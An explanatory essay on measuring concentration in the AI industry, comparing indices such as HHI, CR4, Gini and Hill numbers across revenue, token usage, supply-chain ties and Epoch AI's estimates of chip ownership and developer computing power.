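# Measuring concentration in AI: compute, revenue, usage, capability lead and political influence

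## What does it mean to say that AI is concentrated?

Concentration is the extent to which a few holders account for most of something, such as the sales in a market or the land in a country. When people call artificial intelligence (AI) concentrated, they usually mean that a handful of companies, most of them American, build the leading models, own the data centres that run them, or take in most of the money. Economists and AI researchers have measured this concentration in many ways, and measures for the same years often lead to opposite conclusions.

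AI use can become less concentrated by one measure and more concentrated by another, as happened on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to more than four hundred language models (AI systems that read and write text) from competing companies. Developers pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed OpenRouter's traffic from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that time, the standard index of concentration among the companies that make the models fell by 26 percent for tokens but rose by 72 percent for dollars, although both calculations cover the same requests. Price probably explains much of the gap. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, still handled almost half the tokens at the end of the period but brought in a much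 smaller share of the spending, most of which went to companies that keep their models closed.

### Five choices behind a figure

A concentration figure depends on five choices: the quantity to divide up, the holders to divide it among, the boundary of the market, the index that turns the shares into one number, and the date or period. On OpenRouter, measuring dollars instead of tokens reversed the trend in concentration, even though the other four choices were the same.

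Other measures can give a different picture of concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence (2025)* traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. Downloads were highly concentrated before late 2022, but concentration then fell steeply as international and online groups, and later unaffiliated individuals, began to build on these models. Downloads are decent evidence of how many people take part in open development but weak evidence of economic weight, because they are free and the count doesn't show whether or how a file was used.

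The holder is the organisation to which an analyst attributes a share, and there is usually more than one candidate. For a single open-weight model on OpenRouter, one company trained the model, another may host it, and a third pays to use it. An AI chip can be attributed to its designer, its owner or the customer who rents time on it. The choice can greatly affect measured concentration. When Borri and colleagues treated each model version as a separate holder, the concentration of spending hardly changed over the period in which it rose sharply by company. The top-earning models changed more often than the top-earning companies. Near the end of the period, only about a third of the top ten models were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with four-fifths of the top ten companies.

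How a market is defined determines which companies count as rivals. OpenRouter handles roughly 2 percent of the world's tokens, and Google alone reported processing more than thirty times as many per month in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately developers who shop around, so its figures may not reflect the habits of people who open the same chatbot every day. Economists face the same problem in other industries. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites research in which concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Both can happen when, for instance, a national chain opens a branch in a town and gives the local shops one more competitor.

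Measured concentration also depends on the index used. The concentration ratio, CR4, is the combined share of the four largest holders. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares, which gives large holders more weight. It ranges from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law (2026)*, a study of the prices companies charge for running language models, gives both for the same market. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the CR4 fell from about 95 percent to 81 percent, while the HHI fell by more than half, from 4,558 to 2,086. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. The CR4 does not change when share moves from the largest firm to others in the top four, but the HHI responds strongly.

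In that series, the conclusion also depends on the date and on whether the analyst reports the trend or the level. Concentration fell steeply, from 4,558, the value that about two equal-sized firms would produce, to 2,086, the value for about five. (Economists call this count of equal-sized firms the effective number of firms.) The level is still high, since American competition agencies now treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", which fits the cutoff of 2,500 that the agencies used before 2023. An analyst could therefore use the same numbers to describe this market as rapidly opening up or as highly concentrated.

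### The layers of the industry

Many disputes about boundaries arise because people have different parts of the industry in mind. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications.

Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips. Nvidia designs the best-known ones and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory from firms such as SK Hynix in South Korea. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. The infrastructure layer consists of the data centres that house the chips and the cloud services that rent them out. Its largest operators,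 called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Data tools cover the text, images and other material that developers train models on, and the software for handling it.

In the model layer, developers use compute and data to train a model once, at great cost, and then run it repeatedly for customers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are organisations whose best models are at or near the highest capability available. Applications are the products people use directly, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant.

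Akimitsu measured many parts of this chain with the HHI and found that concentration rises towards the physical inputs. Model use scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410, both under the 1,800 mark. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all. Further up the chain, production of gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores close to 9,800.

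The broad pattern looks reliable for the chip layers, but two of the five choices change between layers. The holder is a country for gallium and the other minerals (China produces nearly all the gallium), but a firm for packaging and lithography. A Chinese near-monopoly made up of several competing refiners differs from a single supplier, even where the scores are the same. The low figure for models also depends on measuring use. Measured by spending on OpenRouter, the index for model makers was around 3,400 in April 2026, which is highly concentrated by any recent American standard.

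An index calculated separately for each layer, such as the HHI, also does not show when one company operates in several layers. Frost and colleagues used language models to read the business descriptions that American listed companies file each year, and counted how many of the five layers each of the large AI firms worked in. The average was two in the early 2000s and is now three to four. Alphabet, Google's parent, makes chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains models and sells applications. Chips that a firm builds for its own use do not appear in sales figures at all. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are at the front in models but have little to sell in compute or cloud, and depend on partnerships and investment deals to build capacity there.

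### Concentration, market power and power over others

Concentration only describes unequal shares. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. A large share does not prove that a firm has market power, because the firm may have grown either by facing no competition or by being better than its competitors. *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* (Basu 2019) makes this point about the whole American economy, and it is why economists prefer to estimate markups, the gap between a firm's prices and its costs. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the economist Chad Syverson goes further and doubts that concentration reliably shows even whether market power is higher or lower.

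In the market for AI models, a company's market share can be a poor guide to its power to raise prices. Seven in ten OpenRouter accounts use models from at least two companies, which is called multihoming. A model maker with a third of the spending there would have trouble raising its prices much if most of its customers already had an account and working code with a rival. It would have much more power to raise prices with the same share if its customers had built everything around its models.

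Power over people and governments is a separate matter. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it as a relation in which one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a policeman who directs traffic to the left has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

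Dahl described such a relation along four dimensions. The base is the set of resources an actor can draw on, such as an American president's veto and right to hand out jobs. The means are the ways of using the base, such as a threat to veto a bill. The scope is the range of things the other party can be moved to do. The amount, which later writers often call the degree, is a change in probability,

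$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of the response if the actor does something and $p_2$ the chance if it does not. If the Senate would raise taxes with a probability of 0.4 after a presidential television appeal and 0.1 without one, the appeal has an amount of power of 0.3 over that vote. In AI, a cloud company's base might be its data centres, its means a discount for developers who train on its own chips, and its scope the developers' choice of hardware.

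Dahl called the base of power "inert, passive" because it does nothing until someone uses it, so we can only infer power from a count of bases. He also saw no valid way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into one scale. For example, a professor can get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half of the students who would otherwise overstay their parking. Dahl thought the question of which of them has more power had no answer. A single score for a company's "total power" over customers, rivals and governments has the same problem.

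David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) applied this to states that had enormous resources and still failed to get their way. Baldwin thought the more likely explanation was that their resources did not suit the task, like a strong bridge hand in a game of poker, and not that they lacked skill or will, as people usually assume. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack but would do more harm than good in a mayoral election. Money can be put to more uses than most resources, but there are many political outcomes it cannot buy. A statement about power therefore needs to specify who is trying to get whom to do what.

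A country can have power over the supply chain with very little market power in the usual sense. Akimitsu points out that a rise in the price of an upstream input barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the input is such a small part of that cost. A country that controls gallium refining therefore gains little by charging more, but it can gain a lot by refusing export licences, since buyers have no other supplier.

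Political scientists later argued about kinds of power that are harder to see. Dahl studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, found that different people were influential in each, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method captured only one face of power, because people can also keep a matter from ever coming up for decision. They added that sociologists studying American towns regularly found power centralised while political scientists regularly found it dispersed, and that each group's methods determined its findings in advance. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third face, shaping what people want so that they never think to object.

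Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* argues that Dahl's 1957 definition of power already covers agenda control and the shaping of preferences, as Lukes conceded in 2015. On this reading, which seems right, the dispute was mostly about how to measure power in practice, rather than a steady improvement in the definition. That measurement problem remains. If legislators never draft a bill on AI because they expect the large companies to block it, no vote and perhaps no lobbying record will show the influence.

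### Where the five measures fit

Analysts mostly measure concentration in AI through compute, money, usage, capability and political influence. Compute and capital are bases of power in Dahl's sense, meaning resources that an actor can use to influence others. A company with a fifth of the world's AI chips can train large models, rent capacity to others or refuse it to them, but its share of chips does not show which of these it does.

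Revenue and usage result from choices customers have already made, so they indicate market power only when combined with evidence on how easily those customers could leave. Revenue can also become a source of power, because a company can spend it on chips or lobbying, and usage may become one if a model with a very large audience affects what its users believe. Revenue and usage shares don't measure either effect. Revenue comparisons also depend on whether a figure covers a completed year or is a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, since a fast-growing company's run rate is much larger than its revenue for the last completed year.

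A capability lead is the gap between the best model and the others, measured in test scores, months or the cost of matching the best model. It is also a source of power, but it can disappear when a rival releases a better model, whereas a data centre remains in place for years. How much power a lead gives its owner depends on how long it lasts and what the owner can do in that time that others cannot.

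Political influence is the only one of the five that is an exercise of power, and it is also the hardest to measure. Lobbying spending is easy to count, but it is only a means of gaining influence. Measuring the influence itself would require Dahl's $p_2$, the probability that the government would have made the same decision if the company had done nothing.

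## How do concentration indices work, and when do they disagree?

Compute, money and usage can each be described as a list of holders and their shares of the total. A concentration index turns that list into one number. The common indices differ mainly in how much weight they give to small holders, and they can rank the same two markets in opposite orders.

### The formulas

Let $N$ be the number of holders and $p_i$ holder $i$'s share of the total, so the shares add up to 1. The simplest index is $N$ itself. It is easy to explain, but small holders can inflate it, since a start-up with one customer adds as much to it as Google does.

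With the holders ranked from largest to smallest, the four-firm concentration ratio is

$$CR_4 = p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

and analysts usually quote it as a percentage. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index covers every holder:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

The sum of squared shares, $\sum p_i^2$, is the chance that two dollars picked at random from everything customers spent in a market went to the same firm. At an HHI of 2,500, the chance is one in four. Academic papers often leave out the factor of 10,000, so an HHI of 0.25 is the same as an HHI of 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, an interpretation that Akimitsu credits to a 1969 paper by the economist Morris Adelman.

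Entropy comes from information theory. It expresses how hard it would be to guess which firm received a randomly chosen dollar:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero for a monopoly and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all $N$ shares are equal.

The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for income and wealth, requires the opposite ranking, from the smallest share $p_{(1)}$ to the largest $p_{(N)}$:

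$$G = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} n\,p_{(n)} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one holder among very many has almost everything.

Suppose four firms hold 40, 25, 15 and 10 percent of a market, and ten small firms hold 1 percent each. If a hundred firms with 0.1 percent each replace the ten small ones, the four leaders' shares stay the same.

| Index | Ten firms at 1% | A hundred firms at 0.1% |
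|---|---|---|
| Count of firms | 14 | 104 |
| Exponential of entropy | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Effective number (10,000 / HHI) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Inverse of the largest share | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CR4 | 90% | 90% |
| HHI | 2,560 | 2,551 |
| Gini | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The HHI barely moves because the four leaders contribute 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 2,550 points in both cases, while the small firms add 10 points in one case and 1 point in the other. Without making any arithmetic errors, one analyst could use the firm count to report that the market had opened up, another could use the Gini to report that it had become much more unequal, and a third could use the HHI to report no change.

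### One family and one outsider

The first four rows of the table are versions of a single formula. Ecologists had met the same problem when they asked how many species a forest effectively contains if most of its animals belong to a few of them. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that the usual answers lie on a continuum and differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer species. The formula raises every share to a power $q$:

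$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0$, every share becomes 1 and the sum is the count. With $q = 2$, the formula gives $1/\sum p_i^2$, the effective number. As $q$ grows without limit, the result approaches $1/p_1$, which depends only on the largest share. At $q = 1$ the exponent requires dividing by zero, but as $q$ gets close to 1 the formula approaches $e^{H}$, the exponential of entropy. Ecologists call these results Hill numbers.

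The power $q$ sets how much a small holder counts. In the example, a firm with 1 percent of the market is a fortieth the size of the leader, so it counts as much as the leader at $q = 0$, a fortieth as much at $q = 1$, and one sixteen-hundredth as much at $q = 2$. The ecologist Lou Jost regards $q = 1$ as the natural midpoint because it weights each species by how common it is. Competition agencies use the HHI, which corresponds to $q = 2$ and so gives large firms disproportionate weight.

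Converting an index into a number of equal-sized holders also makes it easier to read. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Their entropies, in base-two logarithms, are 3 and 4, although nearly anyone would call the larger community twice as diverse. Converting the entropies back gives 8 and 16. The raw HHI has a similar problem. It falls by 1,667 points when a market goes from two equal firms to three, but by only 100 points when it goes from 50 equal firms to 100. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025), a study of how widely control of cryptocurrency systems is spread, prefers entropy because the HHI shrinks towards zero in systems with very many participants. That objection is fair for the raw index but no longer applies once the analyst takes the reciprocal.

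Every member of the family also has what Jost, following Hill, calls the doubling property. If each firm splits into two equal halves, $D_q$ doubles, whatever the shares were. The split replaces each $p_i^q$ with two terms of $(p_i/2)^q$, which multiplies the sum by $2^{1-q}$, and the outer exponent turns that factor into 2.

Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, arrived at the same family from statistics, where the question is how many independent observations a weighted sample is worth. They show that the results always come in the same order:

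$$D_0 \ge D_1 \ge D_2 \ge D_\infty$$

Someone can therefore make a market look more crowded by choosing a lower $q$, or more concentrated by choosing a higher one, unless all the shares are equal, in which case every $q$ gives the same result.

The family also lets a reader work out roughly how big the largest holder is from the HHI alone. The leader's share is at least $HHI/10{,}000$ and at most the square root of that. An HHI of 2,560 therefore puts the leader somewhere between 26 and 51 percent. (Martino and Elvira give the matching limit on $D_2$ as twice $D_\infty$, which is a slip. It should be the square of $D_\infty$.)

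The Gini lies outside the family because it measures something else. Two equal firms have a Gini of 0, and so do a hundred equal firms, although the HHI is 5,000 in one case and 100 in the other. The algebra that Martino and Elvira use to link the HHI to equal shares makes the difference visible:

$$\frac{HHI}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{N} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

The term $1/N$ reflects how few holders there are, and the sum of squares reflects how unequal their shares are. The two parts are 714 and 1,846 points in the market with 14 firms, and 96 and 2,455 points in the market with 104. The increase in firms and the increase in inequality almost cancel out in the HHI, whereas the Gini measures only the inequality.

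Martino and Elvira convert the Gini, too, into a number of holders, $N(1-G)$. In the example, the arrival of the tiny firms roughly triples this number, from 4.4 to 13.4, even though the market becomes more unequal by the Gini itself.

A Gini also depends heavily on who counts as a participant. Dropping the ten small firms from the example and rescaling the other four shares to 100 percent lowers the Gini from 0.69 to 0.28, while the effective number falls only from 3.9 to 3.2. This matters for AI because nobody has a complete list of developers, and the cutoff for inclusion is often a practical decision about the data.

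### When some shares are missing

Market trackers tend to name the biggest few firms and group the rest as "other". Akimitsu squares each named firm's share and includes "other" in the market total, but leaves it out of the sum of squares. This assumes that "other" consists of countless tiny firms. Any other split would raise the index, so the result is a lower bound.

A ceiling is nearly as easy to find. If the tracker has named the largest firms, no firm within "other" can be bigger than the smallest named one. Write $s_i$ for the named shares in percent, $s_k$ for the smallest of them and $R$ for the unnamed remainder. Then

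$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2 \;\le\; HHI \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2 + R\,s_k$$

If a tracker named all four leaders in the example, the HHI would be between 2,550 and 2,650, a range narrow enough for almost any purpose. If it named only the top two, the range would be 2,225 to 3,100.

A lower bound on the HHI is a cautious estimate for arguing that a market is concentrated, but not for arguing that it isn't. Akimitsu uses lower bounds for both arguments. One is the figure of about 1,150 for the use of AI models, which Akimitsu places below the American threshold for highly concentrated markets. The HHI for that data is still below the threshold at its highest possible value. The largest provider had a 19 percent share and no other reached 16 percent, so the HHI cannot exceed $19^2 + 81 \times 16 = 1{,}657$.

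The CR4 alone allows a much wider range of HHI values. A CR4 of 90 percent could describe a market with four equal leaders and an HHI just above 2,000, or a near-monopoly in which one firm holds nearly all of the 90 percent and the HHI is about 8,100.

### The merger thresholds

The threshold that analysts quote for a "highly concentrated" market comes from US merger policy. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidelines on which mergers they are likely to challenge. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 edition defines a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is above 1,800, and an increase of more than 100 points as significant. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it would exceed both thresholds.

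The 2010 edition set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500 and called markets from 1,500 to 2,500 "moderately concentrated". In a highly concentrated market, the agencies then presumed harm only if the merger added more than 200 points. The 2023 edition returned to 1,800, which was the threshold from 1982 to 2010, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. This moved the threshold from the equivalent of four equal-sized firms to about five and a half.

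The increase from a merger is simple to calculate. If firms with $a$ and $b$ percent combine, the HHI rises by

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

In the example, a merger of the firms with 15 and 10 percent would add 300 points and fail the test under either edition. But the leader could buy all ten of the 1 percent firms one at a time, adding 80 points with the first purchase and fewer than 100 with each of the others. It would end up with half the market, and the HHI would rise from 2,560 to 3,450. The agencies can examine a series of purchases together, but none of these would exceed the threshold on its own.

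These thresholds have no special standing outside merger review. The US Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the guidelines reflect the agencies' enforcement policies and do not bind courts. Most of the AI markets that analysts compare with the 1,800 threshold have no merger pending, and often nobody has shown that the analysts' market definition would be accepted in an antitrust case.

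### Does a high HHI mean high prices?

The standard objection is that the HHI does not measure market power. There is one textbook setting where it does. In a model that goes back to the French economist Cournot, firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. The average margin, meaning the part of the price that exceeds the cost of making one more unit, is then

$$\text{average margin} = \frac{HHI}{10{,}000 \times \varepsilon}$$

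where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. Even here the HHI is only half of the answer. At an HHI of 2,560, the margin is about 26 percent of the price if $\varepsilon$ is 1, and about 6 percent if $\varepsilon$ is 4.

Outside the Cournot model, a high HHI need not mean high markups. Two firms with equal shares have an HHI of 5,000, but if they sell the same product and compete on price, they can drive the price down to cost. Model developers set prices and sell products that differ, so the Cournot formula describes their business poorly.

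Akimitsu sets out the economists' case against inferring market power from concentration. Berry and colleagues warned in 2019 against reviving an older school of economics that did this, and asked for studies of particular industries instead. Carl Shapiro argued in the same year that a national figure may not correspond to any real market, and that analysts have to find out why concentration rose in each market. The trend also depends on how markets are defined. Benkard and colleagues found in 2026 that the median index fell in narrow product markets between 1994 and 2019, while broader measures of concentration rose.

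Akimitsu replies that a concentration figure is informative when the analyst draws the market where substitution is hard. Each layer of the AI supply chain is a single production step, and a chip designer who cannot get advanced packaging has no substitute for it. This answers the worry about boundaries well, at least for packaging, lithography and refined minerals. It works less well for the use of AI models, which Akimitsu measures by traffic on OpenRouter, where most accounts use models from more than one company. It also does not answer Shapiro's other point, since a high index for a well-drawn market does not show how the leader got there. That history may not matter much to a buyer with no alternative supplier, but it usually matters to a court or a regulator.

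American merger policy has moved closer to relying on market structure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the "unifying theme" of the 2010 merger guidelines was that mergers should not create or entrench market power, whereas the 2023 guidelines appear to emphasise market structure and harm to competition in general.

### Counting ties between companies

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to apply several of these indices to the AI industry at once, and a good example of how they disagree. It builds a network of organisations from public documents, starting from 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. For each developer and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, the researchers ran Google searches that combined the developer's name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language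 model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded which organisations had dealings with each other, and the type and direction of each dealing.

The researchers merged duplicate names, treating DeepMind as Google, for instance, and dropped organisations that appeared in fewer than three records. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. When they checked 50 records by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and they could no longer check the sources of the other four.

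One study measured concentration in a whole network of companies and in parts of it, counting only established ties. It defined a company's share as its fraction of all ties.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | HHI (0 to 1) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 0.025 | 39.7 |
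| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Compute and hardware has the highest Gini, at 0.881, but an HHI of only 0.054. That is 540 on the merger agencies' scale, less than a third of the threshold for "highly concentrated", although single production steps in the field score above 8,000. The Gini is high because the busiest tenth of the 740 companies hold 85.5 percent of the ties, while hundreds of others have only a few each. The HHI depends on how the ties are divided among the 74 companies in that busiest tenth. By the limits given above, the busiest company has between 5 and 23 percent of all ties. The HHI corresponds to an effective number of 18 companies, which is small compared with 740 but large for a market.

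The study's counting method also lowers the HHI. Every tie joins two companies, and the shares appear to add up to 1 across companies, so no company can have more than half. Even if every tie in the industry ran to Nvidia, the HHI would be only about 0.25. A tie also counts the same whether it represents a small software integration or tens of billions of dollars in chips. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that weighting companies by revenue would give a higher figure.

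The researchers count each kind of tie between two companies once for every month in which a document reports it, so a single long alliance can add more than a hundred ties to the count. Documents linked Microsoft and OpenAI by investment in 48 months, by partnership in 47 and by supply in 39. The shares therefore partly reflect how often journalists write about a company.

The indices also rank the parts of the network differently. Data is the least concentrated part in the table by Gini, but investment is the least concentrated by HHI. Investment's HHI is less than half that of data because its ties are spread over nearly four times as many companies.

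The search design probably raises all of these figures. Every query named one of the 36 starting developers, and the fifteen best-connected companies in the results all come from that list. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is densest around the large model providers. They also treat the effective number of 27.6 for models as a sign of good coverage, since it is below 36. But the starting list could equally have produced that number, because a search that begins with 36 names will tend to find ties clustered around about that many companies.

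The indices disagree most about the trend. Cen and colleagues calculated them for successive three-month periods from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini and the share of the busiest tenth fell during 2023 and then rose. The effective number also rose over the period, and the researchers conclude that concentration is increasing. But a rising effective number means a falling HHI, and so less concentration. The table of fourteen and 104 firms shows how this can happen. When many small participants arrive, the Gini rises even if the leaders' shares stay the same.

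The share of the busiest tenth has another problem: the tenth includes more firms as the network grows. In the market of 14 firms, the top tenth is one firm with 40 percent. In the market of 104, it is ten firms with 90.6 percent, although no leader has gained share. So the evidence supports a narrower claim than the researchers make, which is that ties became more unequally spread among a growing number of companies, while the number of companies that matter, as measured by the HHI, rose.

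The study also ranks individual organisations, and the leader depends on how centrality is defined. Google has the most ties, 1,345 against Nvidia's 1,163, and the highest betweenness, which measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which gives a high score to organisations that other high scorers point to. Because ties in this network run from supplier to customer and from investor to recipient, OpenAI's lead probably reflects how much money and computing power it receives from well-connected companies. Nvidia can reach the most organisations within two steps down the chain, 1,817.

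None of these rankings places the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in the top fifteen. It ranks first only under SpringRank, which scores organisations by how far upstream they are. TSMC has fewer reported dealings than the famous model developers, but most of the industry depends on its chips.

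## How concentrated is computing power?

Counting AI chips measures the industry's resources more directly than counting business ties. The main public counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute. The first, *AI Chip Sales*, is a database of how many AI chips each maker has delivered. In 2026 Epoch AI added estimates of who owns the chips and who uses them. At the end of 2025, computing power was highly concentrated by maker, much less concentrated by owner and probably less still by user. The evidence is also weaker for owners than for makers, and weakest for users.

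### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many of each chip they sell, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates the numbers from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the "compute" revenue that the company reports each quarter, separately from networking equipment, and assumes that 95 to 99 percent of it comes from hardware. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split this revenue between chip generations, then divides each part by an average price drawn from press and analyst reports. For the H100 and its close successor, the H200, it puts the 2024 price between $25,000 and $32,000.

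One good check on the result is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. The revenue method gives similar figures, 4.3 million and 2.54 million. But a Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so the method's net undercount could approach 900,000 H100s' worth of computing power. The undercount would be smaller if Nvidia sold many of the weaker Blackwell variants, which the researchers think is possible.

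The figures for other makers are based on weaker evidence. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs) and, until 2026, kept all of them in its own data centres, so there was no sales revenue to count. The researchers estimate what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the chips and orders them from TSMC, and divide that by an estimated price per chip. They rely mainly on a number that Amazon disclosed for its Trainium chips, and on analysts' estimates for Huawei's chips.

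Revisions to these estimates can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that new assumptions about when Google moved to newer TPUs raised the estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent in January. In March, Amazon's disclosure led Epoch AI to cut its estimate for the Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million.

To add up different chips, the researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e):

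$$\text{H100e} = \sum_j n_j \,\frac{f_j}{f_{H100}}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of chips of type $j$ and $f_j$ is that chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now widely used. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, and 1.4 million of them equal about 920,000 H100e.

These speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance also depends on memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed usually limits performance. Two fleets with the same H100e total might therefore serve quite different numbers of customers.

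By this measure, chipmakers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of those chips were running, because Nvidia records a sale on delivery, often to a company that assembles servers, and the final buyer still has to install them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If installation across the industry lagged delivery by one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it lagged by two quarters, about 12 million were.

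### From chips to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has told investors that its five largest customers, almost certainly the five hyperscalers, provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI splits that revenue using analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft first with about 21 percent of Nvidia's total data-centre revenue.

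They then raise their estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 revenue to about 13 percent, because if it had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending just as Meta was building more for AI. They also correct for the lower prices hyperscalers pay, perhaps 5 to 10 percent less than other buyers, which get them 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

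Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to smaller owners that nobody has fully listed. Many are "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, with about 0.85 million H100e including chips awaiting installation. Other smaller owners include government-backed projects outside the United States and companies such as Tesla. Smugglers also took between 0.3 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, so Chinese customers may have obtained more Nvidia computing power illegally than through official channels.

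### From electricity to users

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so sales and ownership records do not show how much computing power they have. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. By OpenAI's own account, that capacity tripled during 2024, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) to 0.6 GW, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the 2025 figure is converted into a number of chips.

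They first account for uncertainty in the 1.9 GW figure, which rounding could put off by up to 50 megawatts (MW). They give a 10 percent chance that it covers whole buildings and not just the computing equipment inside, in which case they divide it by between 1.1 and 1.7. They also allow for error in OpenAI's own total, which they consider slightly more likely to be too low than too high. These adjustments give a median of 1,950 MW, with a 90 percent range from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

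The next step needs a mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so the researchers assume that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, after a short delay. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, which means that one megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of those provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's estimated mix works out at about 890:

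$$1{,}950 \text{ MW} \times 890 \text{ H100e per MW} \approx 1.74 \text{ million H100e}$$

The 90 percent range is 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second calculation, which divides OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing ($16.3 billion) by rental prices, gives 1.64 million. Since the first method is based on power and the second on spending, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the central figure is about right.

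The estimates for the other large developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are mostly less secure.

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An estimated 46 percent of Google's running chips |
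| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | About half of Meta's running chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centres |

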